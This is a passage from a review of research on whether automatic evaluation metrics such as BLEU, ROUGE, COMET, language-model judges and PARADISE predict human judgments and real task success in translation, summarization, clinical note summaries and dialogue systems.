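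The thresholds also depend on how closely the systems are related. For a baseline and an improved version of it, a gain of 2 BLEU points matched human preference about 90% of the time. For unrelated systems, the same gain matched it about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Callison-Burch and colleagues had suggested this pattern in 2006. The 90% figure may be too high because the collection includes the earlier Microsoft data, where the choice of which new versions people rated had depended partly on BLEU.

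All the metrics were less accurate on the newest part of the collection, from 2022 and 2023, with BLEU at 61.3% and CometKiwi-22 at 74.5%. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that newer systems may be closer in quality, but the test sets and the rating procedure had changed too. Almost none of the systems used large language models, so the thresholds may not hold for current systems.

### Translation inside another program

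All these studies check metrics against human ratings. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues, 2023) instead checks them against success on an end task. In one of its examples, a user asks in Chinese whether Cambridge has any good Jamaican food. The translation reads "Does Cambridge have a good meal in Jamaica?", so a restaurant-finding program would search in Jamaica.

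They tested three tasks, each with a model that works only in English:

- Semantic parsing turns a question about flights into a database query, which has to return the correct results.
- Question answering picks the answer out of a paragraph, and the words have to match the reference answer exactly.
- Dialogue state tracking records what a user has asked for, such as a cheap restaurant, and every detail has to be right.

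The test sets contained the same items in English and in other languages. Moghe and colleagues first ran each model on the English originals and kept only the items it got right. They then machine-translated the other versions of those items into English and ran the model again. If it failed, they attributed the failure to the translation and called it a breakdown.

The researchers scored the translations with nine metrics. For each metric, task and language, they chose a cutoff on separate development data and counted any score below it as a prediction of a breakdown. They compared predictions with outcomes using the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation for two yes-or-no variables that is 1 if every prediction is right and about 0 for random guessing. They then averaged the results over languages. "DA" versions of COMET were trained on ratings on a 0–100 scale, "MQM" versions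 were also trained on errors marked by experts, and "QE" versions use no reference.

| Metric | Semantic parsing | Question answering | Dialogue state tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| chrF | 0.234 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| BERTScore | 0.205 | 0.127 | 0.071 |
| COMET-DA | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| COMET-MQM | 0.132 | 0.027 | 0.204 |
| UniTE | 0.225 | 0.012 | 0.262 |
| COMET-QE-DA | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.145 |
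| COMET-QE-MQM | 0.211 | 0.033 | 0.094 |
| UniTE-QE | 0.155 | 0.032 | 0.192 |

Moghe and colleagues follow a convention that treats coefficients below 0.3 as negligible, so by their standard every metric failed on every task. The best values are still above chance. If half of all translations caused breakdowns and the two kinds of mistake were equally common, a coefficient of 0.25 would mean that the metric was right 62.5% of the time. That is too unreliable for deciding which translations to trust. Learned metrics were clearly ahead in the comparisons with ratings, but here only some of them had a clear advantage, and only in dialogue state tracking. A majority vote of the three best metrics for each task hardly helped, which suggests that they make similar mistakes.

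The researchers examined about 100 of COMET-DA's mistakes in each task, half of them false alarms and half missed breakdowns. In 49% to 73% of the false alarms, depending on the task, the translation had no error and was often just worded differently from the reference. Most of the missed breakdowns were mistranslations, often of a name. Writing "Lester" for "Leicester" is a minor error to a reader, but it sends the program to the wrong place. One translation of a flight request left out "United Airlines" and still scored 0.51, far above the cutoff of −0.028. A correct translation, "Sunday afternoon from Miami to Cleveland", scored −0.1, below the cutoff.

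The test was somewhat unfair to the metrics because the English model was sometimes at fault. It caused 25% of the mistakes the researchers examined in semantic parsing, 20% in question answering and 5% in dialogue. One parser failed because a good translation said "direct" flights instead of "nonstop" ones. Correcting for such cases would raise the coefficients, but these percentages don't suggest that the metrics would become reliable.

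A more serious objection is that developers mostly use metrics to compare systems, and a metric that is almost useless on single sentences can still rank systems correctly. Suppose the task succeeds on 70% of one system's translations and 60% of another's. Successful translations score 0.6 on average and failed ones 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. The correlation between score and success is only about 0.23, similar to the best results above, but the better system still has the higher average, 0.57 against 0.56. If each system were tested on a separate set of 100 sentences, the better system would score higher about 63% of the time. This would rise to 86% with 1,000 sentences per system and over 99% with 5,000.

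Averaging over a larger test set cancels out a metric's errors only if they are random. If one system paraphrases more and the metric gives paraphrases lower scores, a larger test set makes the wrong ranking more certain. BLEU seems to have underrated Systran for this reason. Moghe and colleagues did not test whether the metrics rank systems by task success, and the two large Microsoft studies compared rankings only with ratings. Good system-level agreement between the metrics and task success is therefore plausible but unproven.

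Editing time is a natural measure of quality for professional translators who correct machine output. Moghe and colleagues cite work by Scarton and colleagues (2019) and Zouhar and colleagues (2021) that ranks translations by how long people take to edit them. Editing time does not necessarily depend on the number of wrong words. In the drug example, typing "not" takes a second, but the translator first has to notice that it is missing.

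Some users need to know whether a particular message has been translated correctly. For *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) visited a US emergency call center that had begun to machine-translate text messages in 55 languages. The software supplier had given the staff no evaluation data. The tool could process Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but local Nepali speakers text almost entirely in Latin letters. A good average score on standard Nepali text would not have revealed this problem. Court and colleagues also warn that people unfamiliar with these metrics may take a high score to mean that no critical errors remain.

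### Recent WMT results and tuning on the metric

In 2025, WMT merged its tests of metrics and quality estimation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) reports that large language models used as judges did well at ranking whole systems, but older reference-based metrics did better on single segments. The choice of metric thus still depends on whether the goal is to compare systems or check individual translations, and robustness across languages remains a problem for both kinds of metric.

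Some translation systems now use evaluation metrics to choose their output. Some generate many candidate translations and keep the one that a quality estimation metric scores highest. Others use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which keeps the candidate most similar on average to the rest, often using a learned metric to measure similarity. Both methods favor good translations, but also translations that the metric overrates. If the same metric is then used to rank systems, it counts those errors as improvements in translation quality.

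Kocmi and colleagues (2024) therefore advise against judging a system with a metric that its developers used to choose its outputs or filter its training data. They also advise against metrics built on the same language model as the system, because such models tend to score their own output higher. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that the automatic scores may favor systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. They released this ranking to help participants write their papers, and the official ranking is based on human ratings.

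## Summaries and generated reports: overlap scores and what readers do

Summaries are harder to score against a reference than translations, because the writer also chooses what to include. Two good summaries of a news story may share few words or facts. The standard metric is still ROUGE, introduced in 2004, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person.

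Suppose the reference summary is "The council rejected the bridge plan" and a system writes "The council approved the bridge plan". Five of the six words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.83. Three of the five two-word sequences match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.60. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and is also 0.83. ROUGE began as a measure of recall, whereas BLEU is built on precision, and many researchers now report an F-measure for ROUGE. A false summary can score well on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, whether researchers report recall or an F-measure.

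### Agreement with ratings

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of summaries that 16 systems produced for 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency (whether the article supports what the summary says), fluency and relevance (whether it picks out the important content). The table shows how closely several metrics agree with the experts' ratings at the system level, measured by Kendall's tau.

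| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

ROUGE-1 and the experts ordered about 71% of system pairs the same way on relevance (a tau of 0.41). With so few systems, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.37 to be significant at the 5% level, and only chrF reaches that on coherence. Newer metrics were not reliably better than ROUGE.

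The last row measures the length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. It isn't a quality metric, but it predicted consistency better than any version of ROUGE in the table. Copied sentences are rarely false, and most of these systems copied a lot. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that this may explain why overlap metrics did fairly well on consistency. If so, overlap metrics would predict consistency less well for systems that paraphrase. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) cites studies in which people strongly preferred summaries by GPT-3, an early large language model, although older systems had much higher ROUGE scores.

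ROUGE can rank two systems in the opposite order from expert ratings. LEAD-3 returns the first three sentences of an article. Bottom-Up, a neural system, beat it by 1.3 points on ROUGE-1 and 2.1 on ROUGE-L (on a 100-point scale), but the experts rated LEAD-3 higher on all four qualities, including coherence (4.16 against 2.73). They also rated LEAD-3 above the reference summaries on all four. Many of those references were bullet points from a news site joined into a paragraph, and some included links or teasers for other stories. A system that learned to copy these faults would gain ROUGE points.

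*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) tested how well metric scores match human ratings when systems are close in quality. It used the SummEval ratings and a second collection, REALSumm, which covers 25 systems. Across all pairs of systems, tau between ROUGE-1 and the ratings was 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. Across pairs less than half a ROUGE point apart, it was 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on REALSumm. Recent papers had reported an average improvement of half a point on this kind of news summary, so a typical published gain was almost no help in predicting which system people would rate higher.

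The estimate for close pairs is rough because only about 24 pairs in SummEval were that close, and a tau of 0.08 means ROUGE ordered 13 of them correctly. The ratings are also noisy. If researchers repeated them on a new sample of articles, the two rankings of systems would agree with a tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85, so some of the disagreement on close pairs could come from the raters. Deutsch and colleagues still expect a long run of ROUGE gains to produce better systems on average, because ROUGE orders pairs well when the gap is 5 to 10 points.

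### Tasks done from summaries

In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) had people use summaries from eight systems to answer questions about a news story, choose which of 11 topic labels applied to it, or score how similar two stories were. Each participant also worked from some full articles and some human-written summaries. The researchers kept the summaries to similar lengths, and no participant saw two versions of the same article within a task. All the participants were graduate students reading in their second language.

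Summaries cut the average time from 73 to 30 seconds for labeling and from 38 to 22 seconds for similarity. Accuracy changed little on labeling, but errors were somewhat larger on similarity. For questions written from the full article, the time fell from 212 to 83 seconds, but the answers scored only about half as well.

The next table shows the Pearson correlations between four metrics and the participants' results across the eight systems. Each range covers the different ways of scoring a task. Embedding Average compares the average word vector of the summary with that of the reference.

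| Metric | Questions | Topic labels | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.51 to 0.56 | 0.40 to 0.48 |
| BLEU | 0.83 to 0.92 | 0.21 to 0.28 | −0.08 to −0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.54 to 0.59 | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Embedding Average | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.51 to 0.56 |

The results for questions are among the best evidence for ROUGE. Half of the question sets came from the reference summaries, where a high correlation is less surprising because a summary that repeats the reference also contains the answers. But ROUGE-1's correlation was nearly as high (0.89 to 0.95) on the questions the researchers wrote from the full articles.

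Pu and colleagues conclude that overlap metrics work less well for tasks that need an overall judgment. The labeling results are weak support for this because the eight systems barely differed. Participants made 1,100 yes-or-no decisions per system, and their accuracy ranged from 87.7% to 90.4% across systems. If the decisions were independent, chance alone would produce about that much spread among eight equally good systems, so there may be no real differences for a metric to predict. The systems differed far more on the similarity task, where the correlation between participants' scores and the reference scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.71. ROUGE's low correlations with those results are stronger evidence, although with only eight systems a true correlation of 0.8 could easily be measured as 0.5.

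GPT-3's summaries ranked second among all the texts for labeling and second to last for questions. They tended to give the gist of a story and leave out times, places and numbers. GPT-3's low ROUGE scores in other studies may thus reflect missing details, which matter to some readers but not to those who only want to know what the story is about.

### Weather forecasts

Programs also write reports directly from data, which requires selecting the facts to mention. In *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, Reiter and Belz (2009) compared wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs from six generators and the original human forecasts on 14 dates. Fourteen experienced readers of such forecasts saw the underlying data and rated each text from 1 to 7 for clarity and accuracy. Three meteorologists wrote the reference texts.

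Across the seven kinds of text, correlations with clarity ranged from 0.40 for ROUGE-2 to 0.70 for NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rare word sequences. Even the 0.70 correlation was significant only under a lenient test. Correlations with accuracy were negative for all five metrics, from −0.12 to −0.38. With only seven data points, these results do not show that higher scores mean lower accuracy, but they give no support for using the metrics to judge content.

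The readers gave their highest ratings for clarity and accuracy to SumTime, a generator with hand-written rules. It ranked fifth of seven by BLEU and sixth by ROUGE-2. A simple template program came second for accuracy but last on every metric. When Reiter and Belz left out these two programs, which chose their own content, the correlation between BLEU and clarity rose from 0.58 to 0.86. Overlap with references was therefore a reasonable guide to the quality of the wording when programs did not choose their own content.

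Reiter and Belz offer a general reason for the mismatch. Overlap metrics measure how closely a text resembles what writers produce, which is not always what serves readers best. The metrics also did better on readability than on accuracy, although accuracy matters more to readers. In an earlier test, when readers found one forecast easier to read and another more accurate, they judged the more accurate one better overall in 55% of cases and the more readable one in 18%.

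This study used ratings as its criterion because testing decisions would have cost too much, and Reiter and Belz call this reliance on ratings a major weakness. They knew of only one set of experiments that had checked whether ratings of computer-generated texts predict what readers achieve with the texts. In those experiments, people picked out an object from a description. They chose correctly more often when the system was rated higher for content, and faster when it was rated higher for language. Ratings can therefore be informative, at least when the task is this simple.

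### Smoking-cessation letters

STOP was a program that wrote personalized letters to smokers from their answers to a four-page questionnaire. Quitting smoking is much harder than picking out an object, and readers' opinions of a letter may have little to do with whether they quit. Reiter, Robertson and Osman (2003) describe the system and its clinical trial in *Lessons from a Failure*, which they published partly because AI papers rarely report negative results.

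The full results appear in *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001). The researchers randomly assigned 2,553 smokers in Aberdeen to three groups. One group got a STOP letter, another got a standard letter made by running the program on a blank questionnaire, and the third got only a thank-you note. Six months later, they asked who had stopped smoking and tested saliva samples for traces of nicotine.

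| Group | Smokers | Confirmed quitters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter | 857 | 30 | 3.5% |
| Standard letter | 846 | 37 | 4.4% |
| No letter | 850 | 22 | 2.6% |

The trial found no benefit from tailoring, but too few people quit in any group to rule out a small one. Without adjustment for differences between the groups, the 95% confidence interval for tailored against standard letters runs from about 2.7 percentage points worse to 1.0 better. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 8% of the control group would quit.

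Recipients were more likely to remember the tailored letter than the standard one (64% against 46%) and more likely to have kept it (29% against 19%). A developer who relied on these signs of interest would have concluded that tailoring worked. Recipients' opinions were less misleading, since the two groups did not differ significantly in how useful or relevant they found the letters. But opinions could not show whether either letter made people quit. That required a comparison with people who got no letter. Self-reports were also unreliable. About a fifth of the people who got no letter said they remembered receiving one, and the researchers could confirm only 89 of the 154 reports of quitting.

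The trial also gives a reason to doubt expert judgment as a criterion. The most common complaint about the content of the tailored letters was that they gave too little practical advice on how to stop. Every standard letter included such advice, but the program put it in only about a third of the tailored ones because, according to a well-established theory of behavior change, the other smokers were not ready for it. An expert who accepted the theory might well have rated the omission as good tailoring. In *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System* (Reiter, Robertson and colleagues), the developers suggest that this rule may have made the letters worse, but they could not tell. Perhaps simply hearing from their doctor was what mattered to smokers, or perhaps tailoring needs far more information than a questionnaire provides.

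Such trials are expensive. This one took 20 months and cost about £75,000, while a study of whether readers preferred SumTime's forecasts or human ones took two months and needed no outside grant.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use a large language model to score summaries. They give the model the source text, the summary, a definition of the quality to judge and a scale. The method needs no reference summary. In *DistillNote* (2025), for example, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored summaries of hospital admission notes from 1 to 5 on relevance, invented facts and support for medical decisions. As a check, two clinicians compared summaries of 18 notes on the same qualities. For decision support, this check compared the model's ratings with the clinicians' opinions, but did not have anyone make a decision using the summaries.

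How well judges agree with people depends on the quality being rated. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports agreement on the SummEval data using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The best agreement between a judge and the experts was 0.726, for consistency, which the paper notes is below the usual threshold for replacing human raters. On fluency, some values were negative. The threshold is demanding, though, since the experts themselves missed it on relevance, where their agreement with one another was only 0.398, compared with 0.798 on consistency.

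How closely a metric matches human judgment also depends on the kind of text. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) tested G-Eval, which uses a language model as judge, on six kinds of text. Its correlation with human evaluation ranged from 0.37 to 0.67. On news it was 0.52, well below the 0.73 of AlignScore, which checks whether the source supports the summary.

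Some results support using models as judges. *BriefMe* (2025) compared a model's ratings of summarized legal arguments with those of human experts. A reviewer then scored the fairness of these ratings from 1 to 5. The model averaged 4.6, and the individual experts averaged between 2.4 and 4.2. The reviewer was one of the paper's authors, so the result is promising but not conclusive. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) also describes a known bias: model judges can rate their own summaries more favorably.

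A single figure for agreement with "humans" can be misleading. In SummEval, the experts' average ratings were almost uncorrelated with the crowdworkers'. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) finds that the same model's scores correlate at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A model 64 times as large did not close the gap, and the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the models did. The experts' scores separated good systems from bad ones, while the crowdworkers' scores varied mainly with the article being summarized.

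This is a good reason to prefer the experts when comparing systems, but they are not typical readers. All three had written academic work on summarization, and neither group used the summaries for anything. Even a judge that matched the experts perfectly would only predict what summarization researchers think of a summary.

### Time saved in clinics

Summaries have an obvious use in medicine, where doctors often have to read long patient records before a visit, but ratings alone can be hard to interpret. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), clinicians gave human-written summaries an average score of 7.39 and GPT-4's summaries 7.00. They also correctly guessed whether a human or GPT-4 had written a summary 89.8% of the time, so the small difference could partly reflect their attitudes to AI. The scores do not measure whether a doctor would work more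 slowly or less safely with the lower-rated summaries.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025) measured how long physicians took to answer questions about patients' records. Access to summaries did not save them a statistically significant amount of time. Yet all the physicians said they were likely to use the tool in practice, and 87.5% said it would improve speed. Some had ignored the summaries altogether after noticing what they took to be small errors. The researchers argue that the test probably understated the benefit, because doctors on a ward face interruptions and return to the same record several times. This is plausible, but the physicians' belief that the tool would improve speed is not evidence that it would.

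Radiation oncology staff surveyed in *The Daily Dose* (2026) also estimated that daily summaries saved them a combined total of about 560 minutes a day, but these perceived savings did not always mean that they spent less time reviewing records.

Electronic record systems log how long clinicians spend in them, so studies can measure time without relying on memory. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (2025) used such logs for 17 clinicians before and after they received a summary tool. Average review time fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds, which would save six minutes over a day of 20 visits. Something else may have changed over the same months, which a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out. The clinicians who were slowest at first improved the most, which the researchers take as a sign of who benefits, but unusually slow clinicians would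 tend to move back toward the average even without a new tool. Shorter review is also an improvement only if the doctor still finds what matters. Pu and colleagues' participants answered questions far faster from summaries, but their answers were much worse.

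## Dialogue systems: response scores and user satisfaction

A conversation is harder to score than a summary because each thing the system says affects what the user says next, and two systems can reach the same result through very different conversations. In 1995 Danieli and Gerbino compared two telephone systems that gave Italian train times. The first read each detail back and asked the caller to confirm it. The second put what it had heard into its next question, so if it misheard Turin as Merano, it asked about trains from Merano and the caller had to notice the mistake and object. The first system completed more tasks, but its conversations were about twice as long, and Danieli and Gerbino had no way to tell whether the extra completed tasks mattered more than the extra length.

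### PARADISE

In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed using callers' satisfaction to settle such trade-offs. Their method estimates how much each measurable feature of a conversation contributes to satisfaction.

Researchers first list the details that the caller and the system have to exchange. For train times, these are the two cities, morning or evening, and the departure time. Callers then carry out set tasks with each system, and researchers compare the details exchanged with an answer key. They measure task success with kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

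κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details that match the key, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. In an invented set of 100 calls, 79.5% of the details match and 7.9% would match by chance, so kappa is 0.78. The correction is meant to make easy and hard tasks comparable, but kappa depends on how researchers calculate chance. The 7.9% comes from pooling all 14 possible answers, although a guess between morning and evening is right half the time. Calculating chance separately for each detail gives an average chance of about 32% and lowers kappa to 0.70. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that pooling inflates the score.

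Next, researchers count the costs of each conversation, such as its length or the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. The callers fill in a satisfaction questionnaire, and a linear regression finds the weights that best predict their answers:

Performance = α × N(κ) − [w1 × N(c1) + w2 × N(c2) + …]

Here c1, c2 and so on are the costs, and α and the w's are the weights. N subtracts from each measure its average over all calls and divides the result by its standard deviation, which puts seconds, utterances and kappa on one scale.

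Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented results for 16 callers, eight for each of two systems. The regression gives kappa a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. System A averages a kappa of 0.83 and 27 repair utterances per call, against 0.66 and 10 for system B. A is 0.24 standard deviations above the overall average on kappa and 0.69 above it on repairs. Its performance is therefore 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44, and B's is 0.44. B scores higher although it succeeds less often. If the weights were 0.80 and 0.20 instead, A would score 0.05 and B −0.05.

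Once researchers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction from call records without surveying anyone. The formula then serves as a metric, and its usefulness depends on how well it predicts satisfaction and whether satisfaction is the right criterion.

### Results from travel booking

Kappa and repairs explain 92% of the variance in satisfaction in the invented data, but the figures from real data were much lower. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a program on telephone systems for planning trips. Walker, Passonneau and Boland analyzed 662 calls to nine systems in 2000 (*Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*). Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues analyzed 1,242 calls to eight systems in 2001, more than half of them about trips the callers meant to take (*DARPA Communicator*). The table shows the main weights. A minus sign means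 that callers were less satisfied when the figure was higher.

| | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in satisfaction explained | 37% | 27% |
| Task completion | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Task duration | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Speech recognition | 0.17 (word accuracy) | −0.17 (sentence errors) |
| Length of the system's turns | 0.12 (duration) | 0.41 (words) |

The same four factors mattered in both years, which is good evidence that the method finds real patterns. But the strongest predictor changed from task completion to task duration, possibly because the evaluation changed. The 2001 calls included more complicated trips, and the researchers relied on callers' own reports of task completion instead of the annotators' judgments used in 2000.

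The explained variances correspond to correlations of about 0.61 and 0.52, both below the 0.70 that Reiter's scale requires for relying on a surrogate. The comparison is a little unfair to the formula, which predicts noisy ratings of individual calls and might predict a system's average rating better. But the 2000 model had not yet been tested on new calls, and a regression usually fits new data less well than the data it was built on.

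The positive weight on long system turns also shows why developers should not treat these weights as advice. Making the system more talkative would raise its predicted satisfaction, but callers might well like it less. Walker and colleagues suspected that long turns were a sign of progress, since a system takes longer to describe a flight than to ask for a date. But when they removed turn length from the 2000 model, the amount of flight information did not become a significant predictor and the fit got worse, and they could not explain the effect.

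### What satisfaction questionnaires measure

Satisfaction and task success can favor different systems. In the 2001 evaluation, system 6 could not book cars or hotels, so it never completed a trip that needed one. System 3 completed every part of the trip in 41% of calls, yet its callers were significantly less satisfied than system 6's. System 3 also misrecognized about 40% of sentences, more than any other system. The callers' preference was reasonable, since only 210 of the 694 real trips needed a car or hotel. But the satisfaction scores would have misled someone choosing a system for complicated trips.

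In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), Hajdinjak and Mihelič question the satisfaction score itself. Researchers calculated it by adding up the answers to the usual eight questions, including whether the system was easy to understand, whether it replied slowly and whether the caller would use it regularly. Hajdinjak and Mihelič cite Hone and Graham's objection that a total is meaningful only if all the questions measure the same thing, and that nobody had shown this.

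They also tested whether the weights carry over from one version of a system to another. In two experiments, 76 and 68 people spoke to a weather information service that seemed automatic, but a hidden person interpreted their speech. That person also decided how to respond in the first experiment, while a program did so in the second.

The two formulas for overall satisfaction had no predictor in common. In the first experiment, satisfaction depended mostly on how often the system replied that it had no data (weight −0.69). In the second, it depended on how often the system checked earlier details, on the time taken and on kappa. The formulas explained 44% and 18% of the variance, rising to 58% and 26% after the researchers removed about 10% of the observations as outliers. In the first experiment, the measurements explained less than 10% of the variance in answers about future use, the question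 closest to practical usefulness.

The same paper contains a partial defense of PARADISE. Hajdinjak and Mihelič point out that the new program steered people toward forecasts that were available, so missing data may have stopped bothering them. If so, the weights changed because the system had improved, and the method correctly reflected that. Walker and colleagues had also warned in 1997 against applying a formula to other systems or tasks before repeating the analysis on many of them. But if an improvement can change the weights, the method loses much of its practical appeal. Developers would need a new survey to find out whether the old formula still applies, and they could then just compare the ratings from that survey.

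Hajdinjak and Mihelič suggest adding up only the questions about the part of the system under test. A questionnaire tailored this way would still miss things that the call records do not capture. Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues applied the method to conversations between librarians and library users in *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*. They found that success and costs alone predicted satisfaction poorly. One of the better predictors was how often the two people talked over each other when they were not discussing the task, presumably a sign of rapport. According to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use PARADISE much less because modern chatbots are arguably too complex for it.

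### Scoring single responses

Chatbot developers often wanted a score that didn't require users, so they borrowed metrics from machine translation. They had the system write the next response in a recorded conversation and compared it with what the person had said. This works badly for casual talk. If someone asks about your plans for the evening, "Seeing a film" and "Nothing, why?" are both good answers, but they have no words in common.

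In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) compared such metrics with human ratings of responses. They found very weak correlations for Twitter conversations and none for technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. Dhar and Søgaard cite this work as a warning against moving a metric from one task to another.

Peng, Galley and colleagues (2022) obtained somewhat better results in *GODEL* by asking raters about usefulness. Crowdworkers compared two models' responses on 4,137 examples and judged which was more useful and which sounded more human. The examples included restaurant and hotel bookings, questions about a passage, and conversations based on Wikipedia or web pages. The table gives the Spearman correlations between four metrics and these judgments.

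| Metric | Usefulness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| BLEURT | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| BLEU | 0.17 | 0.13 |

All the metrics except BERTScore tracked usefulness better than humanness. Peng and colleagues suggest that chrF, which counts shared character sequences, did well because a useful answer often has to contain an exact name or year, leaving little room for paraphrase. The setup probably helped too, because in the Wikipedia and web conversations, for example, the models received the same sentences that the person had used to write the reference response. By contrast, a system for Ubuntu users has to find the solution itself, and there may be several.

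Part of the difference comes from the raters, who agreed more about usefulness than about humanness (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.26 and 0.20, respectively). Noise in the criterion, here the ratings, lowers the correlation, as it did in the headline tests described earlier. A rough correction is to treat alpha as the reliability of the ratings and divide each correlation by the square root of alpha. After this correction, BLEURT correlates equally with both qualities (0.42), but chrF still correlates more strongly with usefulness (0.63) than with humanness (0.48). This suggests that only chrF was clearly better at measuring usefulness than humanness.

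The crowdworkers also rated the responses as onlookers who did not need a restaurant, and nobody checked whether a response helped anyone book one. The result is a good reason to ask raters about usefulness, but it is not evidence that any of these metrics predicts whether users succeed.

### Components and whole conversations

Many booking systems have four components in sequence, which interpret the user's sentence, keep track of the request so far, decide what to do and word the reply. Developers usually score each component on single turns from recorded conversations. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) assembled complete systems from different components and tested them in full conversations. The components' single-turn scores were not always consistent with the whole system's performance.

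A recorded conversation continues the same way whatever the component does, so a single-turn test cannot show how a mistake affects later turns. In the train example, both systems misheard the departure city, and either error would count against the speech recognizer. But both callers corrected the mistake and found the same 8 p.m. train. Similarly, in the travel-booking data, System 3 had the worst speech recognition in 2001 but was in the top group for task completion. Errors can also accumulate. If the system acts on a misheard date, the rest of the conversation may be about the wrong day, and the test recordings may not include that situation.

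### Simulated users

Testing full conversations with people is slow, so researchers often use a program that simulates the user. The program gets a goal, such as booking a cheap hotel for two nights, and talks to the system until it achieves the goal or quits. Takanobu and colleagues tested their systems with both simulated users and people. They concluded that simulated users behave differently from real ones but are a reasonable substitute early in development.

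Language models have made simulated users much more flexible, and researchers now use them for tutoring, writing and programming, as well as for the simulated patients discussed in a later section. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected thousands of conversations in which people used a chatbot to answer exam questions. Training a simulated user on some of these conversations raised the correlation between accuracy in simulated and real conversations by more than 0.2 on new questions.

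Gains against simulated users can carry over to people. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model in simulated conversations to ask questions and suggest ideas instead of just answering. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with its help, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the comparison model, and the work took 10.4% less time. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing systems.

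### Theory-of-mind scores and conversations

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Benchmarks for it usually consist of short stories with multiple-choice questions. In a typical story, someone moves an object while another character is out of the room, and the model has to say where that character will look for it. Developers hope a model that does well on such questions will also understand its users better.

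In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with four methods for improving theory-of-mind scores. Two were prompts, one telling the model to anticipate the user's needs and the other telling it to take the user's perspective. The remaining two were reinforcement learning and further training on example stories. The researchers applied the methods to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, but could not use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o.

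None of the methods reliably helped with practical tasks in simulated conversations. On the ChatBench questions, overall accuracy changed by between −1.8 and +0.3 percentage points. The only significant change in any subject was a 6.6-point drop in physics for the Llama model trained on stories. Results for writing documents and code were no better.

Results were more encouraging for emotional support, where Gong and colleagues scored the models' replies on seven qualities, including listening, empathy and safety. The prompt to anticipate needs raised GPT-4o's average score from 7.37 to 7.58 on one set of counseling conversations and from 7.36 to 7.54 on another. Both gains were statistically significant.

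The researchers then recruited 100 people to discuss a problem such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, participants ranked anonymous replies from the versions of one model. They showed no significant preference among the versions of either GPT-4o (p = 0.52) or Llama (p = 0.94). They ranked the anticipating version of GPT-4o first 29% of the time, compared with 22% for the original.

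The improvements may still have had some value to users. Only about 50 people ranked each model's versions, so the study could easily have missed a small preference. Each conversation also continued from the reply the participant ranked first, so participants may not have had a whole conversation with one version. Gong and colleagues suggest that the gains were real but too small to notice, which fits the data.

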